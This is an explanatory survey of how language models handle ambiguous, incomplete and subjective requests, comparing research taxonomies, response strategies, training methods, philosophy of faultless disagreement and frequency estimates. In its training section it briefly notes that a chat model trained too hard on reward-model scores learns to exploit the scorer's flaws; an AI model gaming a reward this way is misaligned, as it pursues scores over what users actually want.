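# Ambiguous, incomplete and subjective requests, and how language models handle them

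## The five categories and the ways a model can respond

Many requests to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, leave out information needed to determine what a good answer is. Researchers call these requests underspecified. A word may have two meanings, the user may have forgotten a detail, or the right answer may depend on who is asking. Researchers try to sort such requests into categories and work out how a model should respond to each.

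Five short requests show how much the missing piece can vary.

- "What is a transformer?" The model would need to know whether the user has in mind the neural network design, the film franchise or the electrical device.
- "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the user has not given.
- "What book should I read next?" A good answer needs the reader's tastes, and probably some idea of what they have already read.
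- "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" Many different explanations would be correct. Choosing among them takes a sense of how much biology the user knows and how long an answer they want.
- "What is the capital of France?" Here the model needs nothing more.

### Five labels on one scale

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, a paper on how to grade model answers fairly, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed a label for each of these kinds. They developed the labels by working through queries from existing test sets and revising as they went.

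An *ambiguous* request has several possible meanings, called readings. One example is "What is a transformer?" An *incomplete* request lacks information the model needs to respond usefully. In "What is the best team in the league?", for example, the user never says which league. The dog question that *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses to introduce its tests is perhaps a clearer case. A model could repeat the rule of 5 mg per kilogram, but the user already has the rule and wants the dose, which depends on the dog's weight.

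The answer to a *subjective* request, such as "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?", depends on opinions or personal values. Words like "best" and "worst" often signal this kind of request. An *open-ended* request, such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", allows many different detailed responses. A *closed-ended* request, such as one for the capital of France, calls for one specific, concise answer.

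Malaviya and colleagues place all five labels on a single scale, which they call the degree of underspecification. At one extreme are requests like the one about the best team, which lack the information a model needs for a meaningful response. Open-ended requests, which allow many valid responses, are towards the other end. Closed-ended requests come last in their table and leave little room for interpretation. Although the antibiotics question is clear in ordinary speech, it counts as open-ended and therefore underspecified, because a grader has to know who is asking to tell a better answer from a worse one. This broad definition affects any headline figure for underspecification, since open-ended is by far the most common label in the queries they sorted.

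One request can carry several labels. The instructions that Malaviya and colleagues wrote for sorting queries give the example "best team in the league", labelled incomplete, subjective and closed-ended. It is incomplete because the user named no league, and subjective because people disagree about what makes a team the best. It is presumably closed-ended because the answer is a single name. So a closed-ended request can still have a great deal missing from it, even though the researchers define such requests as leaving little room for interpretation.

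The line between ambiguous and incomplete is harder to draw. The same instructions define an incomplete query as one that lacks information essential to understanding its intent, and an ambiguous query as one with multiple possible interpretations. A rough practical test is whether someone could list the possible readings in advance. They could for "transformer", but not for the question about the dog, whose weight might be almost anything. "Who played Annie?", an example from Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), is harder to classify. It looks incomplete because the user hasn't said which version they mean, but it also looks ambiguous because there is a short list of candidate answers, with different actresses playing the role in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Su and Cardie count it as ambiguous, along with "Who was the president?", but other researchers draw the lines differently,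 so two studies of "ambiguous" questions may have tested rather different things.

Whichever category a request falls into, the remedy is context, meaning facts about the user, the purpose or the wanted format that are missing from the request. Malaviya and colleagues write context as follow-up questions with possible answers. Some questions concern the user, such as their expertise, age or location, and others concern the response, such as its focus, length or level of detail. For a request to name the best team in a football league, the questions cover which league the user means, whether "best" refers to championships or squad strength, whether current form or history should count, and whether the user is interested in men's or women's football. For someone baking a first pumpkin pie, they cover dietary restrictions, servings and time.

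Users often leave out relevant information without noticing. In a plain-language account of their work, Malaviya and colleagues give the example of "Is coffee good for you?", where a good reply depends on whether the person has high blood pressure or is pregnant.

### Six ways to respond

A model can respond to an underspecified request in several ways. "What is the best team in the league?" is a convenient test case because it leaves both the league and the standard for "best" unspecified.

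| Response | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Guess silently | "Real Madrid." |
| State an assumption and answer | "Assuming you mean Spain's La Liga and are counting titles, Real Madrid." |
| Answer several readings | "By titles won: Real Madrid in La Liga, Bayern Munich in the Bundesliga, Juventus in Serie A." |
| Ask | "Which league do you mean, and do you care more about current form or past titles?" |
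| Abstain outright | "I can't say without knowing which league you mean." |
| Present a range of views | "In La Liga, people who count titles tend to say Real Madrid. Others put more weight on style of play and would say Barcelona." |

In the last reply, the model addresses the disagreement over "best" but guesses the league without saying so. Each type of response addresses only some of the gaps, and a model can combine several types in one message.

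A silent guess and a stated assumption may lead to exactly the same answer, but a user who reads "assuming you mean La Liga" can spot the mistake. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful version of the silent guess, in which the system rewrites the request before answering it. For example, if a user of a marketing tool asks what a segment is and then types "How many do I have?", the system turns this into a question about how many segments the user has. A correct rewrite keeps the conversation running smoothly, but a wrong one gives the user a confident answer to a question they did not ask. Tanjim and colleagues rate this policy as high risk when it goes wrong, because the user is unaware of it. They rate covering all the readings as low risk, and asking the user to clarify as no risk.

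A silent guess can also come about in two ways. The model may not notice that anything is missing, or it may notice and answer anyway. The user sees the same reply in both cases. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) study deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. They examine separately whether an agent recognises the gap and what it does next. Su and Cardie make a similar distinction by asking a model to judge a question in one test and to answer it in another.

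Answering several readings works well when the list is short. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), a user asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia, then asks "What other state ruled it?" That could mean the state before Bohemia, the state after it, or the one that ruled in the 14th century. A model could cover all three in one long sentence, but Saparina and Lapata prefer to pair each answer with its reading so that the user can find theirs quickly. For some requests, the answers can't be combined. "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" may apply the budget to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs a different database command. Saparina and Lapata cap their lists at five pairs and suggest that a clarifying question may be better beyond that.

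Answering a clarifying question takes the user time. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) uses the request "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" to weigh the effort each response demands against how useful the final answer is. A direct yes or no takes a second to read but may be worthless. A long hedge, with separate advice for a wedding, a job interview and a barbecue, will probably contain the right answer, but the user has to find it. The paper defines clarifying as asking at most three questions and interrogating as asking more. Interrogating would get closest to what the user wants, but Herlihy and colleagues think no sensible user would sit through it.

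A clarifying question is also pointless if the model could not use the reply. *What Is a Clarification? (2026)* says a model should ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably provide, and should abstain if it cannot answer reliably under any reading. Under this rule, the right response depends on the model as well as the wording, so a weaker model may need to decline a request that a stronger one should clarify. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer? (2026)* lists similar conditions for a worthwhile question: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user is able to reply, the model could not answer correctly without that reply, and it has the relevant facts once the request is clear. A model should ask if its attempts at an answer differ because the request has several readings, but asking will not help if they differ because it is making up facts.

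Researchers use the word "abstention" more broadly than the table does. Kirichenko and colleagues apply it to any response that refrains from directly answering, including "I don't know", a caveat or a clarifying question. *Know Your Limits (2024)*, a survey of the subject, also includes giving multiple perspectives without stating a preference. By these definitions, most of the lower half of the table is abstention. Su and Cardie, however, count refusals and clarifying questions separately. An "abstention rate" from one paper can therefore include behaviour that another paper leaves out.

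### How training shapes a chat model

Which response a model tends to give depends a good deal on how its developer trained it. The model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. At this stage it is called a base model, and it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" supplies the right name, then continues with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia. To correct this, developers first train the model on examples of requests with good responses, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

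In preference training, the next stage, the model writes several responses to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score how much raters would probably like any response. The chat model then writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Formally, the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a chat model trained too hard on its scores will learn to exploit its flaws. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*,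 a textbook, notes that companies usually keep updating the comparisons and the reward model rather than running the process once.

A clarifying question is a candidate response like any other. It becomes more or less common depending on whether raters prefer it to the alternatives.

Reasoning training replaces the raters' judgement with a check of whether the answer is correct. The model writes out long working before its final answer, and the developer rewards it when that answer is correct. In Lambert's example, scoring an explanation of opportunity cost takes judgement about clarity and completeness, while scoring an answer to "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" takes a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with 77. For programming tasks, the developer can run the model's code against tests. The training loop repeatedly samples many answers to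 many such questions and shifts the model towards the correct ones. This method suits tasks whose results a program can check, many of which are closed-ended questions that include all the necessary information. In the simplest version, a response that ends by asking the user something gets no reward because it contains no answer to check, unless the developer has added a reward for asking.

Much of the research on these behaviours uses language models as judges to label or grade the output of other models, because reading tens of thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive. Kirichenko and colleagues use a judge to label whether each response abstains. The judge that Su and Cardie use marks whether a response contains an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or some combination of these. Malaviya and colleagues used a model to sort their queries into the five categories, and other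 models to compare pairs of answers and pick a winner or declare a tie. Judges can also replace human raters in preference training, in which case the chat model may inherit their biases. Earlier studies had found that judges favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, so Malaviya and colleagues kept the two competing models off each judging panel. A more basic problem remains, because a judge comparing two answers to "Is coffee good for you?" has no information about who asked and has to guess about the user, just as the model did.

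## Why the categories differ in theory

People leave out much of what they mean, as when a regular at a café asks for "the usual", and listeners usually fill it in without trouble. The philosopher Paul Grice explained much of this as inference. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and saying about as much as the purpose requires, and from that they work out what the speaker must have meant. They draw on what another philosopher, Robert Stalnaker, described as the *common ground*, the information that both sides accept and take each other to accept. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build common ground as they talk, by checking and correcting one another.

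Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, a master's thesis on detecting underspecified questions, argues from this tradition that speakers save effort by leaving out whatever the listener can recover from the setting, the conversation so far or general knowledge. A language model can recover much less. It may have the date, a rough location from the user's internet address, the earlier messages in the chat and, in some products, memories of previous chats. Two Germans talking to each other could ask "When did we become a unified country?" without saying which country they meant, but when Huang put the question to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, it took "we" to mean the United States.

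How much harm the habit does depends on what kind of thing is missing, and researchers have tried several ways of pinning that down.

### An answerer that knows everything

A model can fail to answer because something is missing from the request or from the model itself. Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, separate these causes by imagining an *oracle*, an answerer that knows everything and is always right. A question is incomplete if the oracle, asked once, returns no answer, and ambiguous if it returns more than one. The reasoning behind the incompleteness test is that no model can answer a question the oracle can't.

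In their worked example, a user tells a model that child x is 4 feet tall and that child y's height is the square root of child x's, then asks how tall y is. The model replies "+2 or -2" because 4 has two square roots. The user objects that heights are positive, and the model corrects its answer to +2.

This question is not ambiguous by the oracle definition, because the oracle returns only +2. A child can't be minus two feet tall. The question looks ambiguous because the model gave a second answer, having done the algebra without ruling out a negative height, which any person would have taken for granted was impossible.

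Because no real oracle is available, Naik and colleagues also give tests that need only a transcript. A question is *possibly incomplete* if the model responds with a question and the user answers it. It is *possibly ambiguous* if the model answers, the user replies with a statement, and the model responds again. The question about the child's height passes this test for ambiguity, even though the oracle would give it a single answer.

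The transcript tests depend heavily on how the model happens to respond. In one example, someone asks whether "this country" has a social security agreement with the UK. The model asks which country, so the question counts as incomplete. In another, a user asks "Can I get Housing Benefit?" The model has a rule about single people under 35 and answers yes, if the user is one of them. The user says they aren't, and the model changes its answer to no. That question counts as ambiguous, although its words have only one meaning and it leaves out the user's age and circumstances. If the model had asked about those first, the same question would have counted as incomplete. A question would also count as ambiguous if the user corrected a plain factual error in the model's answer.

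Naik and colleagues ran these tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on six sets of questions. On MedDialog, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors, they classed 92% of opening questions as incomplete and 8% as ambiguous. When they moved information from a further turn into the opening context, 21% were incomplete and 61% ambiguous. They attribute the shift to subjective input and multiple interpretations that the added context did not remove. The shift may also have occurred because a model with more details is more likely to attempt an answer than to ask for information, which would move questions from incomplete to ambiguous. They also report that every question needing more than one turn was incomplete or ambiguous. This result is nearly guaranteed, because almost any exchange that continues past the first reply fits one of the two patterns.

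A different problem is that the oracle knows too much. Naik and colleagues suppose that it knows everything up to the present, including other people's conversations. It would presumably know what the dog in the prednisone question weighs and return the dose. It would also know whether the person asking about transformers had just left a cinema. Taken literally, the definitions would leave hardly any everyday request incomplete or ambiguous. They work better if the oracle knows every public fact and the text of the conversation but nothing else about the user. It would then return three answers about transformers and no dose for the dog.

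Even then, someone has to decide what counts as an answer. The limited oracle could give the dog's owner a table of doses, one for each possible weight. If each row counts as an answer, the question becomes ambiguous. Naik and colleagues assume that no question is both incomplete and ambiguous, though they accept that real questions can presumably be both.

### Where knowing every fact is not enough

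Suppose someone asks the oracle who the greatest philosopher of the 20th century was. It knows every book the candidates wrote, everyone they influenced and which of their arguments failed. It might still return one name, several names or none, and the definitions don't determine which.

The difficulty arises partly because the label "subjective" covers two different kinds of request. One kind, such as "What book should I read next?", depends on the user's own taste. The user can supply the missing facts, so the request is much like an incomplete one. If the model asks what the user has enjoyed lately, the reply will at least narrow the choice.

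The answer to "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" depends on a contested judgement. If the model asked "Greatest by what standard?" and the user said influence, the model could answer a narrower question about influence. But part of the disagreement is whether influence is what makes a philosopher great, so the original question would remain open. The user may also have no standard in mind and may have asked to hear what other people think.

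Kirichenko and colleagues define subjective questions as those whose correct answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience, which covers both kinds. Their separate category, *answer unknown*, is for questions that have no documented, commonly agreed answer and would stay unanswerable even with further details. The question about books belongs only under "subjective", while the one about philosophers arguably belongs under both.

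Philosophers have studied such contested judgements as *faultless disagreement*. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. In one example, Olivia thinks Matisse was better than Picasso and Felicity thinks Picasso was better. Both have seen plenty of the work and thought about it carefully. It seems possible that neither has made a mistake, and even that each would be making one if she changed her mind. Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, discusses a dispute over whether Mozart or Beethoven was the better composer, which is very similar to the question about philosophers.

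There is a short argument that faultless disagreement can't happen. Either Matisse was better or he wasn't. If he was, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he wasn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The argument doesn't depend on art, so it applies to any disagreement. Philosophers have responded in several ways, and each implies a different reply from the oracle.

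Realists accept the argument. They hold that one of the two women is wrong, even if nobody can find out which, and that the oracle would return a single name. Kölbel objects that this ignores an obvious difference. People who disagree about how many others are in a room assume somebody has miscounted, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume anyone has made a mistake. A milder realist can say that both women reasoned flawlessly and one of them still has a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, since it is hard to see how a flawless method, applied to all the evidence, could produce a false belief.

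Indexical relativists say there is no real disagreement. On one version, "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse", so Olivia and Felicity are reporting their own preferences and both reports are true. The user could then settle the question about philosophers, as with the question about books.

Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, objects to the view that statements of taste only describe the speaker's own reactions. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor", her "no" is out of place because she is talking about herself. But if John says the chili is tasty and Mary replies "No, it isn't", her "no" is natural because she is contradicting him, which she couldn't do if both were only reporting their own reactions. Reading "fun" as "fun for most of us" doesn't help much either, since someone who hated a roller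 coaster won't call it fun just because a survey shows that most people enjoyed it.

Kölbel adds the case of someone who changes their mind. On Monday this person believes that Matisse is better and that they prefer Matisse. After a day of looking at paintings, they decide that Matisse isn't better. They now think the first belief was false but the second was true, because they did prefer Matisse on Monday. That would be impossible if the two beliefs had the same content.

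Expressivists instead hold that such judgements express attitudes, which are neither true nor false. Kölbel replies that if the judgements have no logical relations to each other, Olivia and Felicity aren't disagreeing. If they do have logical relations, he argues, one can rebuild the original argument without the word "true".

Both Kölbel and Lasersohn conclude that truth is relative in these cases. Olivia and Felicity disagree about the same claim, which is true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's. Neither has made a mistake, which would mean believing something untrue from her own perspective. On this view, the oracle would have to choose whose perspective to adopt before it could return a name. Lasersohn applies the analysis to "fun" and "tasty" but leaves open whether it covers words like "good" and "beautiful", so applying it to "greatest philosopher" goes further than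 Lasersohn does.

Some philosophers don't accept that there is anything here for a theory of relative truth to explain. Zouhar examines three notions of disagreement in *In Search of Faultless Disagreement* and finds none that would satisfy someone who wants both parties to be correct. Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that the kind of faultlessness people observe is compatible with realism. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) defends a version in which one party believes something false but both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. In *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Davis discusses a related view that Crispin Wright once held, that people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree without any fault in their reasoning, though only one of them is right.

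Whether Hu or Kölbel is right, setting out the main views and the reasons for them seems the better default for a model. If Hu is right, a correct name may exist, but someone can follow every rule of good reasoning and still miss it, so a model has no dependable way to find it. If Kölbel is right, there is no single correct name. A bare "Wittgenstein" therefore presents one side of an argument as settled, and a clarifying question won't settle it. Indexical relativism, if true, would be an exception, but Lasersohn's point about "no" is a serious problem for it.

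The philosophy also suggests a rough way to tell contested requests from ambiguous ones. Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, contrast faultless disagreements with *merely verbal* ones, which may not be disagreements at all. If two people argue about whether transformers are dangerous, one thinking of substations and the other of neural networks, the argument ends once they spell out what they mean. But people can agree on what they mean by "philosopher" and still argue about who was the greatest.

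Looking for words like "best" is a less reliable test, because they also appear in factual requests, such as one for the best time in the women's marathon. Davies (2021) argues in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism* that faultless disagreement doesn't depend on a special class of predicates. If that is right, no list of signal words will pick out all the contested requests.

### Rival ways of sorting requests

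Other researchers start from the wording. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) sorts underspecified questions into four types, based on which part of the question is unsettled.

- **Missing necessary components.** "Ok Google, what's the capital?" names no country.
- **Undetermined words or references.** "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" could be about the football team or the baseball team.
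- **Undetermined perspective or granularity.** A question about when the First World War broke out could mean the political break or the start of the fighting.
- **Undetermined standard or preference.** A request for the best smartwatches of 2023 gives no standard for "best".

The types rest on distinctions from linguistics, which Huang explains in detail. An ambiguous expression, such as "the Giants", has a few separate meanings. A vague one, such as "expensive", has a general meaning but no fixed cut-off. Few people would call coffee beans expensive at $1.50 a pound and most would at $20, but at $9.25 it is hard to say. A third kind of expression, such as "Paracetamol is better", is a grammatically complete sentence but leaves out what paracetamol is being compared with.

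The least familiar type concerns perspective. Huang illustrates it with a philosopher's example about a Japanese maple whose owner has painted its red leaves green. "The leaves are green" is true if a visitor wants to know how they look, and false if a botanist wants naturally green leaves for research. Some linguists say that "green" is ambiguous here, but Huang argues that it has one general meaning, which people can apply in different respects.

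Huang tested an early version of the scheme on real questions and dropped some categories that matter a great deal in theory. For example, few of the sampled questions were unclear because their grammar allowed two readings, as in "I saw a man with a telescope". A question can belong to several of the four remaining types. Huang accepted this overlap because the aim was to teach models to notice underspecified questions, which doesn't require giving each question a single label.

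Two other schemes are based on what the model should do. One is CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues published in 2024. It collects requests that a model should not simply comply with, for reasons that range from usefulness to safety. As Huang describes it, one of its main classes is *incomplete requests*, which a model cannot answer with the information provided. That class includes underspecified requests, incomprehensible requests, and requests that rest on a false presupposition.

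Kirichenko and colleagues sort underspecified questions by where information is missing. With *underspecified intent*, the question itself leaves out information, so it is unclear what the user wants. With *underspecified context*, the question is clear but the material it refers to lacks a necessary detail, as when a maths problem asks how many apples are left without saying how many there were at the start. The difference affects whether asking the user for clarification will help. Users generally know what they meant, but someone who has copied a faulty maths problem from a worksheet may not know the missing number.

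| Scheme | What decides the category | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | How much the request leaves open | Incomplete, ambiguous, subjective, open-ended, closed-ended |
| Naik and colleagues | How many answers an oracle returns | Incomplete (none), ambiguous (more than one) |
| Huang and colleagues | Which part of the question is unsettled | Missing components, words or references, perspective or granularity, standard or preference |
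| CoCoNot | Why a model should not simply comply | Incomplete requests (underspecified, false presupposition, incomprehensible), alongside classes for other reasons |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Why a model should abstain | Underspecified intent, underspecified context, subjective, answer unknown, false premise, stale |

Different schemes can classify the same request differently. CLAMBER, another dataset that Huang and colleagues review, is a collection of "ambiguous" questions that includes "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" and "Tell me how to reach New York". Neither contains a word with two meanings. Malaviya and colleagues' definitions would make the first incomplete or subjective, because it depends on the mother's tastes, and the second incomplete, because it lacks a starting point. A request for the best smartwatches is subjective in Malaviya and colleagues' scheme because of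 the word "best", while Huang and colleagues treat it as missing a standard that the user could supply.

Some questions that are treated as ordinary in one dataset are classed as underspecified in another. "Who is the richest club in the championship?" comes from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where the accepted answer is Manchester City. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which counted as an error. Huang and colleagues point out that the question doesn't specify the championship, the measure of "richest" or the date. Models usually scored better after the researchers rewrote such questions to add the missing details.

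To combine labelled questions from three datasets, Huang and colleagues replaced the finer categories with two labels, "underspecified" and "fully specified". They left a fourth dataset, AmbigNQ, out of the main collection. Its annotators had searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question, and people who search that hard will find gaps in questions most readers would consider clear.

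### Ambiguity for a particular model

Most of these categories describe a request without reference to the model that receives it. *What Is a Clarification?* argues that this is incomplete because what the model knows also matters. Its example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has the answer Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer to give, so it doesn't have to choose between two as a model that knows both films would.

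The paper calls the number of correct answers a question admits its *world ambiguity*, which is essentially the count that Naik and colleagues get from their oracle. *Model ambiguity* is the number of those answers that a given model can produce. For the snake question, world ambiguity is two for every model, while model ambiguity may be two, one or zero. The paper's policy is for the model to abstain when its model ambiguity is zero, answer when it is one and ask for clarification when it is two or more.

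It isn't clear in advance which of a model's candidate answers are sound, so the researchers devised a way to estimate how many are. They ask the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each candidate, the model writes a clearer version of the question that should lead only to that answer, such as one that specifies the 1967 film. It then answers the clearer question several times, and the researchers keep the candidate only if the model reliably gives that answer. In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, this method recovered the right set of answers better than the alternatives did.

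Larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest produced far fewer than the questions allowed. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity were close to chance at predicting whether a question was ambiguous for the model being tested. The check can miss errors, since a model that is consistently wrong about a fact will give the same wrong answer every time.

The policy for a count of one is harder to accept. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user thinking of the 1967 film would get a wrong answer with no warning. The paper acknowledges that its count leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. A model may well have learned that there was an earlier film without learning who was in it. Such a model could answer "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson", which adds four words and lets the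 user see that the answer is about the wrong film. A model with a search tool could also look up the older cast, so its count depends on its tools as well as its training.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how these differences affect whether a model should guess or ask. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts a penalty *c* for the user's time and patience. The most likely reading of the request has probability *p*, and the model can answer correctly once it knows which reading the user meant. Guessing then scores *p* on average, and asking scores 1 − *c*. Asking is better when *c* < 1 − *p*, that is, when the penalty for asking is smaller than the chance of guessing wrong.

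Suppose asking a question lowers the score by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8. If *p* is 0.7, guessing scores 0.7, so the model should ask. If *p* is 0.9, guessing scores 0.9, so the model should answer without asking. Guessing and asking score the same when *p* is 0.8.

Wrong answers often do harm, so suppose they score −*L* instead of 0. Guessing then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking is better when *c* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*). At *p* = 0.9, a penalty of 1 lowers the score for guessing to 0.8, the same as for asking. A penalty of 4 lowers it to 0.5, so the model should ask even though its guess would be right nine times out of ten.

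The model could also answer every reading of the request. Suppose each answer after the first lowers the score by 0.05, because the user has more text to get through. With three readings, this approach scores 0.9 whatever the values of *p* and *L*, because the reply always contains the right answer. With these values, it scores higher than asking a clarifying question when there are up to four readings, the same when there are five, and lower when there are six or more.

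Another option is to state an assumption and let the user correct it. If a correction lowers the score by 0.3 and the user always makes one when needed, the expected score is 1 − 0.3(1 − *p*).

| Response | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently, no penalty | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Guess silently, penalty of 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Guess silently, penalty of 4 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask first | 0.80 | 0.80 |
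| Answer all three readings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| State an assumption, user corrects it if wrong | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Stating an assumption scores so well because it inconveniences the user only when the guess is wrong, whereas a clarifying question does so every time. But these figures are for a user who catches every wrong assumption. If users catch only half of them and act on the rest, the score at a penalty of 4 and *p* of 0.7 drops from 0.91 to about 0.2, far below the score for asking.

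The inputs to the calculation differ by category. For the dog's dose, no single weight is likely, so *p* is close to zero, and the penalty for a wrong guess is high. The model should ask, or perhaps give a short table of doses by weight. For an open-ended request, a poor guess scores more than the 0 assumed in the calculation, because a general explanation of antibiotics, for example, is of some use to almost anyone. If that explanation scores 0.85 on average and a perfectly tailored one scores 1, asking a question can gain at most 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 lost by asking.

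When a request calls for a contested judgement, the user's reply to a clarifying question may not settle the answer. If *r* is the chance that it does, asking beats guessing only when *c* < *r*(1 − *p*), where *c* is the penalty for asking and *p* is the chance that a guess is right. If *c* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.7, *r* must exceed two-thirds. A value that high is plausible for "What book should I read next?" but much less so for "Who is the greatest philosopher?"

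Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on the model's ability. Suppose it answers correctly only half the time, even when given the intended reading. At *p* = 0.7, guessing scores 0.35 and asking scores 0.30, so asking is now worse than guessing, although it was better for a reliable model. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, guessing scores −0.30 and asking −0.20, both worse than saying "I don't know", which scores 0.

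## What labelled queries and chat logs show

The case for asking clarifying questions more often depends partly on how many real requests have something missing. To find out, researchers have labelled large collections of requests and studied logs of people's conversations with models. The labels give rough frequencies for the five categories, and the logs show what models did and how users reacted, though usually not why.

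### How common each category is

Malaviya and colleagues randomly sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them into the five categories.

| Label | Share of queries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 76.17% | 2,727 |
| Closed-ended | 27.46% | 983 |
| Subjective | 18.69% | 669 |
| Incomplete | 18.27% | 654 |
| Ambiguous | 1.87% | 67 |

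The open-ended and closed-ended shares add up to more than 100%, so GPT-4o must have given both labels to at least 130 queries, although the definitions make them sound like opposites. A request with two parts, such as "What is the capital of France, and how did it become the capital?", might get both.

At most about a fifth of the queries were incomplete or ambiguous. Malaviya and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each query needed more context. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries (53%), so at least 846 of the open-ended queries did not get a yes from all three.

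Even 53% is a high estimate of the share of requests that call for a question. The models wrote follow-up questions for these queries, and an average of 9.32 per query passed a check for importance, which is more than most users would want to answer before getting a recipe for pumpkin pie.

These frequencies also come from benchmark queries, which are not a sample of everything people ask. About 70% of the queries came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Some visitors presumably go there to test the models, so the queries may include more riddles and fewer practical tasks than ordinary use.

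Public chat logs have a similar problem. *How2Everything* (2026) compares two of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, with OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT. Data analysis makes up 0.4% of conversations in OpenAI's figures, 1.9% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5.2% in WildChat.

People also put part of a request outside the text, such as in a picture. For *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), Choi, Son and colleagues collected 86,052 questions with pictures from Korean online forums. One person had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove "this", meaning the metal part that remained. Anyone labelling the text alone would call the question incomplete. The study can't show how common such questions are, because the researchers kept only 653 after removing subjective questions, questions that strong models could already answer and questions that made sense without the picture.

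### Why estimates of ambiguity run from 2% to over 50%

The figure of under 2% for ambiguous queries is much lower than the one in earlier work by Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), who reported in *AmbigQA* that over half of the questions they studied were ambiguous. They built their dataset, AmbigNQ, from 14,042 questions in Natural Questions, the set of Google searches. Huang and colleagues left AmbigNQ out of their main collection.

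Min and colleagues gave crowd workers each question and a search box for English Wikipedia, and the workers looked for every plausible answer. When they found several, they edited the question slightly for each one so that the new version had only that answer. For the development and test questions, two workers did this separately, and a third checked and combined their lists unless the lists already matched.

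One of the questions was when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. Wikipedia gives two dates, 4 November 2001 for the premiere at a London cinema and 16 November for the general release. The person who typed the question had probably never thought about the difference.

Workers tended to find more ambiguity when more of them checked each question. In the training set, where only one worker examined each question, 47% of questions had more than one answer. With two workers and a checker, the share was 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set, although the test set also contained more difficult questions. Min and colleagues suspect that workers on their own missed some answers. Even two trained workers often listed different answers to the same question.

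GPT-4o, by contrast, sorted queries into categories and had no instruction to research every possible answer. The description of the "ambiguous" category gave a word with several senses as its example.

The two studies also differ in what they count as ambiguous. Min and colleagues grouped 100 of their questions by the source of the ambiguity, and some fell into more than one group.

| Source of ambiguity | Share | Example |
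|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | The season of *Grey's Anatomy* in which Meredith and Derek marry: informally in season 5, legally in season 7 |
| Which property | 27% | The number of episodes in a season, with or without a bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | The career sacks of Clay Matthews, a name shared by two American football players |
| Which type of answer | 16% | Who sings a song: the group or its lead singer |
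| Which time | 13% | The release date of the "new" season of *Family Guy* |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement |

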